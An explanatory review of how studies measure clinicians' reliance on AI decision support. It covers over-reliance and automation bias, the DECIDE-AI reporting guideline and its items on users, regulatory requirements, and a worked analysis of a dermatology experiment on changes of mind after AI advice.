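# Evaluating clinicians and AI together: user variability, over-reliance and changes of mind in clinical decision support

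## Why studies test the clinician and the AI together

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient while they are deciding what to do. The first such computer systems date from the 1970s. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, sort them by where the advice comes from. In a knowledge-based system, programmers write if-then rules based on guidelines or published research. One such system in an intensive care unit prompted nurses to measure blood glucose at intervals that depended on the patient's earlier readings, and episodes of dangerously low glucose became less common. The newer kind uses a machine-learning model that finds statistical patterns in past data, and its output may be a mark on a mammogram or an estimated risk of sepsis.

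With either kind, the clinician makes the decision, and American device law depends on that. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which of these programs count as medical devices. Programs that analyse medical images do. A program that works from written records and single test results can avoid regulation as a device only if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis of each recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. In the FDA's view, programs for urgent decisions fail that condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. These rules concern what clinicians could do with the advice, so researchers have to observe clinicians to learn what they actually do with it.

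### Three things to measure

An evaluation can measure the AI's accuracy on past cases with known answers, the decisions of clinicians who use the AI, or what happens to patients. *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care*, a 2011 overview, describes an expected chain of effects in which decision support improves decisions, better decisions improve clinicians' performance, and patients benefit. Trials of the older systems only partly confirmed this. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, from 2018, reports that summaries of those trials estimated modest gains in adherence to guidelines and modest reductions in illness. Individual trials ranged from large improvements to none, and a few found unintended harm.

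Giving clinicians an accurate AI model may not make them more accurate. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a randomized trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The model alone scored 92%. Physicians with access to it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Testing how clinicians' decisions affect patients' health takes longer. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard double reading. Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have done harm, so the investigators also counted interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and the investigators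 concluded that AI-supported reading was no worse by this measure. None of the trial's three analyses that Sánchez reviews measured deaths from breast cancer.

### A hundred cases

An AI's accuracy does not determine how accurate a clinician will be when using it. Suppose a clinician and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Both are right in 60 cases, only the AI in 25, only the clinician in 10, and neither in 5. Working alone, the clinician scores 70 and the AI scores 85.

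Since there are only two possible answers, the clinician and the AI disagree in exactly the 35 cases where only one of them is right. If the clinician keeps every answer on which they agree, the pair scores 60 plus the number of those 35 cases in which the clinician's final answer is right.

| How the clinician settles disagreements | Correct where only the AI was right (of 25) | Correct where only the clinician was right (of 10) | Score of the pair |
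|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 12.5 on average | 5 on average | 77.5 |
| Always follows the AI | 25 | 0 | 85 |
| Usually knows whom to believe | 20 | 8 | 88 |
| Always knows whom to believe | 25 | 10 | 95 |

A clinician who chose the wrong answer every time the two disagreed would score 60, so the pair could score anywhere from 60 to 95 with the same 85% accurate AI. The highest possible score depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. If the AI had been right in all 70 of the cases that the clinician got right, and in 15 others, their separate scores would still be 70 and 85, but the pair could not score above 85, however well the clinician chose between the two answers.

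Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. The clinician who always follows the AI does this in the 10 cases where their own answer was right, and so gets all 10 wrong. They also end up with the AI's wrong answer in the 5 cases where both were wrong, although the advice changed nothing there. Researchers disagree about whether to count those 5. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found two main conventions, each used in ten of them. The older one counts every case in which the user finishes with the AI's wrong answer, which gives 15 in this example. The other, from 2023, counts only those where the user's first answer differed from the advice, which gives 10. Readers comparing rates of over-reliance across studies need to know which convention each study used.

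Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. The clinician who ignores the AI does this 25 times. The one who tosses a coin does it 12.5 times on average, and also over-relies in 5 of the disagreements. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and the last row of the table shows this done perfectly.

Complementarity means that the clinician and the AI together do better than either alone, which here requires a score above 85. Even always following the AI, which raises the clinician's score by 15 points, does not achieve this. The clinician has to resolve more than 25 of the 35 disagreements correctly. The clinician in the fourth row resolves 28 correctly, but if that clinician had kept only 4 of the 10 good answers instead of 8, the pair would have scored 84, one point below the AI alone.

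Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over information that contradicts it, is one cause of over-reliance. A trainee who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI because she cannot tell that it is wrong has also over-relied, but she had no contradicting information to neglect. The distinction matters in practice because a warning about bias will not give the trainee the knowledge she lacks.

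### Origins in aviation and psychology

The example assumes, probably too generously, that the clinician's own answers stay as good once the AI is available. Aviation research gave early reason to doubt this. In a 1998 study of pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described automation bias as using automated cues instead of searching vigilantly for information. This bias can lead to omission errors, in which the automation fails to detect a problem and the person misses it too, and commission errors, in which the person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

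In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in 80 students performing a simulated flight task. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map never did.

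On the six events that the aid missed, students using it overlooked an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid made them worse at something they could do almost perfectly unaided. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it 3.92 times out of six on average. Over the whole session, however, the aid helped, with its users responding correctly to 88.67 events and the other group to 83.68. An investigator who looked only at these totals would have judged the aid useful and missed both kinds of error. The aid itself was right on 88 events, so its users, like the clinician who always follows the AI, did about as well as the machine alone, even though the gauges in front of them would have allowed a perfect score.

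In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested ways to reduce the two errors. Neither a second crew member nor a prompt to verify each instruction made a measurable difference to either error. Students who had learned about the errors beforehand obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. These rates can't be assumed to hold in medicine, because the students had infallible gauges, while a radiologist looking at a faint shadow has no infallible source to check the advice against. But people may look less carefully when they expect a machine to look for them, and that mechanism is still relevant to medicine.

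Psychologists approached the subject by studying how people use advice from other people. In the judge-adviser set-up, which dates from the 1990s, a participant, the judge, makes an estimate, for instance of the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. Because the experimenter has the judge's answers from before and after the advice, they can measure its effect on each judgement. Researchers who study AI have adopted this set-up, with the AI as adviser and the human user as judge.

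### Trust and reliance

An easier way to study advice is to ask users how much they trust the system, but this measures an attitude rather than behaviour. Trust is a willingness to depend on something in the expectation that it will serve one well, while reliance is the act of adopting the advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that the relationship between the two is not linear, because people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. A tired radiologist may accept a mark on an image that she half distrusts, and another who thinks highly of the software may still overrule it for a patient he has known for years.

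Skitka's students underestimated their aid, guessing that its instructions were correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They would have looked sceptical on a questionnaire, yet they obeyed about two thirds of the wrong instructions. Their estimates of the aid's errors correlated with the number of wrong instructions they obeyed, but with a magnitude of only 0.44, which leaves about four fifths of the variation between participants unexplained.

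Trust ratings have a further problem that better questionnaires would not fix. A rating describes the system as a whole, but whether reliance was appropriate depends on the individual case. The clinician who always follows the AI and the clinician who always knows whether to believe the AI or themselves might well give it the same high rating, although the first scores 85 and the second 95.

Simple counts of behaviour can mislead in a similar way. A clinician who never looked at the AI's output would still agree with it in 65 of the 100 cases, because the two reach the same answer independently. In the other 35, the AI is right in 25 and wrong in 10. Suppose two clinicians each switch to the AI's answer in 25 of those 35 cases, so that both finish in agreement with it in 90. One who switches in the 25 cases where the AI is right scores 95, while one who switches in 15 of those and in all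 10 where the AI is wrong scores 75. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know the correct answer to each case and what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis likewise object that measures of agreement and switching don't account for whether the advice was correct.

### Types of study and the order of answers

In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of past images or cases, and their answers don't affect any patient's care. Every reader can see the same cases, and investigators can score both the readers and the AI against a reference standard, the answer treated as correct. They can also deliberately include wrong advice, which would be unethical in a clinic. Written-case experiments work the same way but use patient descriptions instead of images. They suit questions of diagnosis and treatment that a single scan can't answer, and the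 GPT-4 trial was one of them. Their weakness is that someone has already selected and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a clinician's work in practice. In both designs, clinicians also know that their mistakes won't hurt anyone.

A live evaluation studies decisions that affect the care of real patients, as MASAI did. It captures time pressure, interruptions and the possibility that clinicians won't open the software. However, the correct answer is harder to establish, because it may take years to emerge and may never emerge for patients who aren't investigated further. Early live evaluations have their own reporting guideline, DECIDE-AI, which covers the users as well as the software.

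Much of the theory of measurement comes from research even further from clinical practice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. The definitions apply readily to medicine, but the rates of over-reliance in those experiments are a poor guide to how a consultant will behave in her own specialty.

Investigators also have to decide when the clinician sees the advice. In a sequential protocol, the clinician answers first, then sees the advice and answers again. In a concurrent protocol, the advice is visible from the start. Twenty of the 22 experiments used a sequential protocol and four used a concurrent one, with some using both. The preference is understandable, because investigators can identify a change of mind only if they have a first answer. But giving a first answer may alter the behaviour under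 study. A clinician who commits to a diagnosis first has already examined the case without help, and may defend that diagnosis more firmly than a clinician who saw the AI's advice from the start. A sequential experiment may therefore understate over-reliance in clinics where the software displays its advice immediately.

A concurrent protocol, in which clinicians see the AI's output from the start, is closer to how such software works, but it does not record their unaided first answer. Investigators can still compare clinicians who have the AI with clinicians who do not, or the same clinicians on separate occasions. This shows whether accuracy rose on average, but not how. If clinicians get 70 of 100 cases right without the AI and 85 with it, they may have followed it in every case. They could also have reached 85 by accepting 20 of the 25 answers where the AI was right and they were wrong,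 and keeping 5 of their own 10 answers where they were right and the AI was wrong.

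## The DECIDE-AI guideline: what early clinical studies should report about users

Readers can tell how a group of clinicians arrived at 85 correct answers only if the investigators recorded and published what the clinicians did with the advice. In 2022 an international group of experts issued DECIDE-AI, a checklist of what to publish from early live evaluations. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, make the fullest case so far for evaluating clinicians and AI together. They argue that such studies have to consider "two collaborating forms of intelligence", the human and the AI system. They also want investigators to account for differences between users and the biases those differences add.

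### A model from surgery

Developers usually test a new system on stored data first. They may then run it silently in a hospital, with nobody acting on its output. Small live evaluations come next, and large comparative trials come last. DECIDE-AI covers the small live evaluations, whatever their design. Vasey and colleagues compare them to the early phases of drug testing, when investigators want to know whether a treatment is safe and how to design a bigger trial.

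The comparison with drugs is limited. The result of a new operation, unlike the contents of a tablet, depends on the surgeon, who gets better with practice. IDEAL, a framework for evaluating surgical innovations, therefore includes two stages (2a and 2b) before any large trial. In these, surgeons refine the operation while investigators plot learning curves and study how results vary between patients and between surgeons. Vasey and colleagues used these stages as a model for evaluating AI, with the clinician in the surgeon's position. The IDEAL Collaboration draws the same parallel on its project page, *DECIDE-AI*, where it calls early studies that emphasize human users a necessary bridge to clinical use.

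The surgical model also explains why the guideline allows developers to modify the AI during a study. Such changes would make the results of a large trial hard to interpret, but they may be the main purpose of an early study, as long as researchers report each change, the reason for it and the outcomes afterwards.

The team chose the items through a Delphi process, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see the group's results and then answer again. In the first round, 123 experts rated the importance of 54 candidate items from 1 to 9 and proposed new ones. The team then dropped two items on health economics and merged, split or reworded most of the others. In the second round, 138 experts rated a revised list of 53. In all, 151 people from 18 countries took part, including clinicians, engineers, regulators, ethicists and patient representatives.

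A consensus group of 16 then met online in June 2021 and voted anonymously on every item. An item needed 80% of the votes cast to pass. The group approved 17 items specific to AI, divided into 28 subitems, and 10 generic items, such as stating the study's objectives. Another 16 experts checked whether the wording was clear and usable.

Vasey and colleagues acknowledge that the panel over-represented Europe, especially the United Kingdom, and that clinicians and engineers outnumbered other groups. The panel also had few published early evaluations to draw on. The checklist therefore records what experts in 2021 thought important, and nobody had yet shown that following it leads to better systems or safer care.

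### The items on users

About a third of the AI-specific subitems deal directly with the people who use the system. Several mention human factors, the study of how people interact with equipment and the other parts of a system.

| Item | What the authors should report |
|---|---|
| 3b | How they recruited users, who was eligible, and how they decided on the number |
| 3c | How they familiarised users with the system, including any training |
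| 5b | Where the system fitted into the clinical workflow, when clinicians used it, who made the final decision and how |
| 7 | Which human factors methods they used, for which uses of the system and with which users |
| 9b | The users' characteristics at the start of the study |
| 10a | How much exposure users had to the system, how often they used it, and whether they used it as intended |
| 12 | How far users agreed with the AI, when and why they departed from its advice, and when they changed their minds because of it |
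| 14a | The results of a usability evaluation against a recognised standard |
| 14b | How users' performance changed with experience |

Recruitment matters because clinicians who volunteer to try new software may not be typical of those who will later have to use it. If a study recruited four enthusiasts and trained each of them for a day, a hospital that plans to give the system to 60 doctors with a one-page leaflet should expect different results. With the information reported under items 3b, 3c and 9b, the hospital can see how the study's users and training differ from its own.

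Item 5b covers who made the decision and the order of events, which shows whether the protocol was sequential or concurrent. If a junior doctor reads the advice but a consultant who never saw it decides on the treatment, a figure for "user agreement" would describe the wrong person.

Item 10a matters because it shows how often clinicians used the system. If they opened it for only 30 of 300 eligible patients, it had little chance to help or harm the other 270, and the 30 are unlikely to be a random selection. Item 14b matters because an average over a whole study can hide changes during it. Clinicians may check the advice carefully in the first week and hardly at all by the tenth, or they may learn which kinds of patient the AI gets wrong. These two trends could produce the same average, but they call for opposite responses.

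All these items rest on the decision to treat users as study participants, which Vasey and colleagues say took long discussion. Clinical researchers usually think of patients as the participants and clinicians as the people who deliver the treatment. But in these studies the investigators also collect data about the clinicians, including their satisfaction and their reasons for rejecting advice, and could reasonably ask for their consent. A clinician's experience can also change how well the system works. Counting clinicians as participants means that their number is a sample size too. A study of 1,000 patients but only five doctors provides little evidence about what other doctors would do.

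### Agreement, departures and changes of mind

Item 12 covers three kinds of information, each of which needs different data. Investigators can report agreement just by comparing final decisions with the advice. To report departures from the advice and the reasons for them, they have to ask clinicians why they rejected it, preferably at the time. To report changes of mind, they need a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the advice.

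Suppose six emergency doctors try out an AI that reads wrist X-rays for fractures, in 200 patients. An empty answer to item 12 might read:

> Doctors agreed with the AI in 90% of cases and found it helpful.

A compliant answer about the same imaginary study might read:

> Doctors recorded a provisional reading for each of the 200 patients, then opened the AI's output for 180 of them. Their provisional reading matched the AI's in 144 cases, and they never changed a reading that matched. In the other 36, they changed to the AI's reading in 18 and kept their own in 18, so their final reading matched the AI's in 162 of 180 cases (90%). Their reasons for keeping their own reading were that the AI had marked an old fracture as new (9 cases), that the tenderness was in a different place (5) and that the image quality was poor (2). They gave no reason in the other 2 cases. Two of the six doctors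 made 13 of the 18 changes.

Both answers give the 90% figure, but in 144 of those 162 agreements the doctors had already reached the same reading as the AI on their own. The advice changed the outcome in 18 cases, half of the 36 in which it could have. Some of the reasons can help developers, who can try to train the AI to recognise old fractures. But the AI can't take account of where the wrist hurts unless someone enters that information. A careful reader of the last sentence would also check item 9b to see whether the two doctors who changed their minds most were the least experienced.

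The compliant answer doesn't show whether the AI helped, because item 12 doesn't require authors to compare the changes with a reference standard. The doctors may have settled all 36 disagreements correctly or all 36 wrongly. Item 13a covers significant errors by the AI or its users, and a conscientious team might count harmful changes of mind there, but a team could satisfy both items without separating positive switches from negative ones.

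Item 12 also doesn't name a metric. The wrist study could correctly report agreement in 90% of the cases where doctors opened the output, agreement in 81% of all patients (162 of 200), or a switch rate of 50% in the cases where doctor and AI first disagreed. A company that wants to advertise acceptance will prefer the 90%, and a reviewer who finds "agreement" in five papers can't pool the figures without working out which numerator and denominator each team used. High agreement may mean little if fractures are rare, because a doctor and an AI that both call nearly every wrist normal will nearly always agree.

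The vagueness is reasonable, because the guideline has to cover systems that detect, diagnose, predict and recommend treatment. A switch rate suits a yes-or-no reading but not a drug dose, where a doctor may move halfway towards the advice. Researchers have proposed metrics for each case, and *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) develops further metrics of the AI's influence beyond agreement. But until authors settle on a few, two studies can both comply with item 12 and still be impossible to compare.

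Under item 12, authors report changes of mind only "if applicable", which leaves another gap. Most clinical software doesn't collect a provisional answer, and adding that step takes time in a busy clinic. Changes of mind are the most informative part of the item, but authors who didn't collect provisional answers can reasonably treat that part as inapplicable, which makes it the easiest to leave out.

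### What the experts left out

The checklist has no item on trust, although the experts discussed it at length. They expected users to adjust their trust as they gained experience with a system and, citing a study in radiotherapy, expected that trust to affect how much the advice influenced decisions. But they had no accepted way to measure trust in clinical AI. The omission probably matters little, since item 12 covers what users did with the advice.

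They left out interpretability, meaning how well a user can understand the AI's output, partly for the same reason. Some of them also doubted that it mattered, since a prediction may be clinically useful even if no one can explain it. Vasey and colleagues note that consensus methods tend to produce conservative guidelines, because nearly everyone must accept an idea for it to be included. They present both omissions as reasons for more research and expect that later versions could add the missing items.

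Comparison groups are optional. Most of the early studies that the team found had one, commonly the same clinicians working without the AI. But the experts judged that a small study seldom has enough patients and users to show a difference in outcomes, and that it should mainly assess safety and usability. This is sensible for planning a trial, but it means that a study can follow the guideline completely without showing whether clinicians do better with the AI. The provisional readings in the wrist study would help a little, because they show what the doctors thought before the advice. They don't show how the same doctors would have read the X-rays if they had known that no advice was coming.

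The guideline also sets standards for reporting a study, not for conducting it. A team that never examined learning curves can satisfy item 14b by saying so and giving a reason. The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, an entry in an international catalogue of reporting guidelines, carries a warning that such guidelines are "neither design nor quality appraisal tools". A badly designed study can therefore satisfy every item on the checklist, but the information reported lets readers see that the design was bad.

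### How well studies comply

Two reviews have scored published studies against the checklist, and both found that authors report little about users. Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, searched the literature up to January 2025 for studies comparing care with and without an AI tool in this condition, and found six among 5,987 records. The median study reported 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items. One of the six described its users, two assessed agreement between users and the AI, and none reported whether the AI or its users had made errors.

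These gaps make the results harder to interpret. In one of the six studies, the tool predicted when a patient could come off a ventilator. Only a quarter of the intensive-care physicians said they used it regularly, and another quarter said they seldom did. If such a tool fails to shorten patients' stay, the predictions may have been useless, or the physicians may not have looked at them. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of the studies also didn't report whether clinicians acted on the advice, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

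Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, scored 19 studies of AI for glaucoma against DECIDE-AI. On average, the studies reported 84.7% of the generic items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. None reported how users learned the system (3c), which human factors methods the investigators used (7), how much users were exposed to the system (10a), how usable it was (14a) or how users' performance changed with practice (14b).

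Neither review can show clearly whether the guideline improved reporting, because many of the studies were published too early to follow it. Three of Gupta's six studies came out between 2012 and 2019. Ten of the 19 glaucoma studies appeared in or before May 2022, the month the guideline was published, and none of the 19 cited it. A rough comparison of the individual scores in the glaucoma review shows no improvement over time. The ten earlier studies reported an average of 8.5 of the 28 AI-specific subitems, and the nine later ones reported 8.4. However, most of the later authors had probably finished their work before they could have heard of the guideline.

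The glaucoma review also has a more basic problem. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues identified early live evaluations by whether patients had given informed consent, which they list as a limitation. But patients can consent to the use of their scans in a study where no clinician receives advice. One of the included papers compared several machine-learning classifiers on retinal scans. Such a study has no users to describe, so its low score reflects how the reviewers selected studies more than careless reporting. Gupta and colleagues required a clinical setting and a control group, so their review is better evidence, but it includes very few studies (six).

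Some studies have used the guideline outside its intended scope, with varying care. *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026), which used language models to extract and classify information from hospital records, adapted the items on intended use, presentation of outputs, human factors and human-computer agreement, and stated that the original guideline was for live clinical evaluation. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), which studied how language models respond to patients' stated preferences in written cases, includes a table titled "DECIDE-AI Reporting Checklist" whose entries don't match the published ones, a problem that an editor who checked only for an attached checklist would have missed. Item 7 in the table is the study's setting instead of human factors, and item 9 is the AI's version and configuration instead of the characteristics of patients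 and users.

DECIDE-AI does not seem to have been revised so far. Its entry at the EQUATOR Network lists only the 2022 publication and a Spanish translation of the checklist.

### Randomized trials and regulators

Once a system reaches a randomized trial, a different guideline, CONSORT-AI, applies. It extends the standard guideline for reporting such trials, and its companion, SPIRIT-AI, does the same for trial protocols. Under CONSORT-AI, investigators describe the expertise that users need and how humans and AI interact, as *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) summarises it. They also report any analysis of the AI's errors. CONSORT-AI has no counterpart to DECIDE-AI's item 12 or its item on learning curves. Investigators could state that experienced radiologists saw the AI's marks and made the final decision, report how many cancers the radiologists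 found, and comply without disclosing how often they followed the marks. Readers would learn the average effect of adding the AI but not how the radiologists produced it.

Authors don't fully meet even these lighter requirements. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* cites a review of ophthalmology trials in which no trial reported every CONSORT-AI item, and a later review of cancer trials that found persistent omissions, including the assessment of errors. *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials* (2026) finds that trial records and published reports also differ substantially in how they define the human user's role. In radiotherapy, *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* argues for documenting how clinicians review, override or act on a model's recommendations from early on, without waiting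 for the model's accuracy to be established.

Regulators have endorsed evaluating clinicians and AI together without specifying how to measure their joint performance. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices. The seventh is that developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team rather than the model alone. The principles are not binding and include no measure of team performance. The FDA's general guidance on human factors recommends that manufacturers watch representative users perform tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm. Such a test may well reveal that nurses misread a risk score, but it is too small and artificial to estimate how often they will accept a wrong one. The agency's position on urgent advice also reflects a concern about over-reliance, but it affects which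 programs the FDA regulates and does not give investigators a way to measure over-reliance.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stay aware that they may tend to rely on it automatically, which the act calls automation bias. Skitka's second experiment showed that such awareness is only a modest safeguard. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists directly, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety legislation, such as medical devices.

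Hospitals can buy many systems that no one has studied in this way. HealthDay (2026) reported on an analysis by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. The researchers could link only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial, and found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. Unregistered studies may exist for some of the others. For most of these devices, though, evidence about how clinicians respond to the advice will have to come from experiments outside the clinic, if anyone has done them.

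## Dermatologists and AI advice: measuring agreement and changes of mind

An experiment can record what the clinician thought before the advice appeared, which most clinical software does not. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge images of skin lesions before and after seeing an AI's opinion. The AI was much more accurate than the dermatologists, yet its advice raised their accuracy by only one percentage point. The paper includes a count of what happened to every answer, so readers can calculate the main measures of reliance from the same data and see how much the result depends on the measure used.

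### The experiment

Most of the dermatologists responded to a single email sent to members of the Professional Association of German Dermatologists in 2023. They were unpaid volunteers with an average of 15.5 years in the specialty, though some had just started and one had 50 years of experience. Each rated 24 lesions online on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), without any information about the patient. The AI's rating then appeared on a second slider next to theirs, and they could change their own.

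The investigators simulated the AI, which gave correct advice on 19 of the 24 lesions and wrong advice on five chosen at random. They told participants that it was about 80% accurate. The AI's mark was always between 15 and 25 points from one end of the scale, so its advice looked fairly confident, but the advice came without an explanation. Participants learned which advice had been wrong only after the last lesion.

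The investigators scored answers from 61 to 100 as right for a malignant lesion and answers from 1 to 40 as right for a benign one. They scored answers from 41 to 60 as wrong for either kind. A "wrong" answer could therefore be a mistaken diagnosis or an undecided one, which affects several of the calculations below.

The dermatologists' first answers were right 63.9% of the time and their final answers 64.9%. The AI alone was right 79% of the time. With the advice, the participant who improved most got four more lesions right, and the one who did worst got two fewer right. Küper and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 4.5, but the test statistic in the paper implies a d of about 0.2. A d of 4.5 would mean an average gain of 4.5 standard deviations, which would be enormous. The standard deviation of the change was itself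 4.5 percentage points.

### Eight possible outcomes

A person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The 223 people each assessed 24 lesions, giving 5,352 answers.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Number of answers | What the dermatologist did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 | Kept a right answer that the AI shared |
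| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Abandoned a right answer that the AI shared |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 | Corrected a wrong answer after right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 | Kept a wrong answer despite right advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 | Found the right answer despite wrong advice |
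| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 | Stayed wrong, as the AI was |

After seeing the advice, participants corrected 139 answers and changed at most 82 from right to wrong. (Some of the 82 may have moved only to the undecided middle of the scale.) In nine other cases, participants moved away from the AI's answer. Including these, 142 changes were for the better and 88 for the worse, a net gain of 54 answers out of 5,352, or 1%.

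Researchers turn such counts into rates. The first two rates in the next table are not in the paper but can be calculated from its counts. They are approximate because they treat each answer as simply benign or malignant.

| Measure | Formula | Result for the dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all answers | 3,611 ÷ 5,352 = 67.5% |
| Switch rate | Moves to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the advice | 221 ÷ 1,953 = 11.3% |
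| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice | 139 ÷ 1,384 = 10.04% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice | 487 ÷ 569 = 85.6% |
| Weight of advice | (Final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer) | About 0.1 on average |

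The denominator of RAIR is the 139 + 1,245 = 1,384 times that a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. The denominator of RSR is the 487 + 82 = 569 times that the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Ideally both rates would be 100%. The dermatologists kept most of their right answers when the advice was wrong, but they also kept nine in ten of the wrong answers that the AI could have corrected.

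Correct advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by 3 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 7. The advice improved their accuracy overall only because the AI was right nearly four times as often as it was wrong. If they had responded the same way to an AI that was less than about 69% accurate, its advice would have lowered their accuracy on average.

In the 1,953 cases where only the dermatologist or only the AI was right at the outset, the dermatologist's final answer was right 626 times, or 32%. Choosing between the two answers by coin toss would have been right 50% of the time, and always taking the AI's answer would have been right 71% of the time. Five of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report this measure, called "accuracy with initial disagreement". It is a harsh measure of the dermatologists, who had been told the AI's accuracy but not their own.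 Working out how far they should have moved towards the AI's answer, given what they knew, requires a Bayesian benchmark like those used in research on chest X-rays.

### Could they tell good advice from bad?

An RSR of 85.6% does not show good judgement on its own, because a participant who never moved the slider again would have had an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of zero. Someone who always copied the AI would have had the reverse. Someone who switched at random in 20% of disagreements would have had, on average, a RAIR of 20% and an RSR of 80%. The two rates add up to 100% in all three cases, so only a higher sum suggests an ability to tell right advice from wrong.

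The dermatologists corrected 10.0% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and kept 85.6% of their right answers when it was wrong, which adds up to 95.6%. They changed the other 14.4% of their right answers to wrong ones, so if anything they were more easily moved when the AI was wrong. The scoring may explain part of this, because a right answer of 35 for a benign lesion became wrong as soon as the slider passed 40, whereas a wrong answer of 35 for a malignant lesion became right only above 60.

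Küper and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. They found that the weight of advice was significantly higher after right advice than after wrong advice, and inferred that the dermatologists could distinguish the two to some extent. However, both averages round to 0.1, and the difference could also reflect prior agreement. Right advice matched what the dermatologists already thought in about two thirds of cases, and wrong advice in about half. A dermatologist who had put a lesion at 65 may have been happy to move to 75 when the AI put it at 83, which would raise the weight of advice even if dermatologists never caught a wrong answer.

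RSR also rests on very few lesions, since all 569 answers in its denominator apparently concern the same five. These seem to have been hard, because the dermatologists' first answers were right in 51% of the cases with wrong advice and 67% of the others. Küper and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the five at random and so did not control for difficulty. A different five might have given a noticeably different RSR, however many dermatologists took part.

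### Weight of advice

A slider shows how far a dermatologist's estimate moves after she sees the AI's, which a yes-or-no answer can't. Suppose she first puts the chance of malignancy at 10%, sees that the AI puts it at 50%, and settles on 20%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the AI's, so the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. If she had moved down to 0% instead, the weight would have been −0.25.

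Some versions of the formula discard the sign. Campagner and colleagues use absolute values, so moving 10 points away from the advice would also give 0.25. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would make the weight in the example 4. Anyone comparing weights between papers should check which formula each one used.

The weight suits estimates and doses, where people often move part of the way toward the advice, as doctors do with advice on treating sepsis. It works badly when the first answer is close to the advice. Moving from 48 to 60 after advice of 50 gives a weight of 6, and if the first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. Küper and colleagues limited the weight to between −1 and 1, which stops such cases from dominating the average but also hides them.

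Very different behaviour can produce the same average weight. If one dermatologist in ten copies the AI exactly and nine ignore it, the average is 0.1, as it is if all ten move a tenth of the way. Diagnoses change in the first case but may not in the second. The weight also doesn't measure whether the advice was right. In the example above, 20% still means "probably benign", and the move was an improvement only if the lesion was malignant.

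### Differences between the dermatologists

In the psychological part of the study, dermatologists who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so they were more likely to follow it whether it was right or wrong. According to the paper, trust explained 24.1% of the variation in RAIR and 21% in RSR, but the test statistics imply much less, about 6% and 4%. The larger figures match the correlation coefficients, which must be squared to give the share of variation explained.

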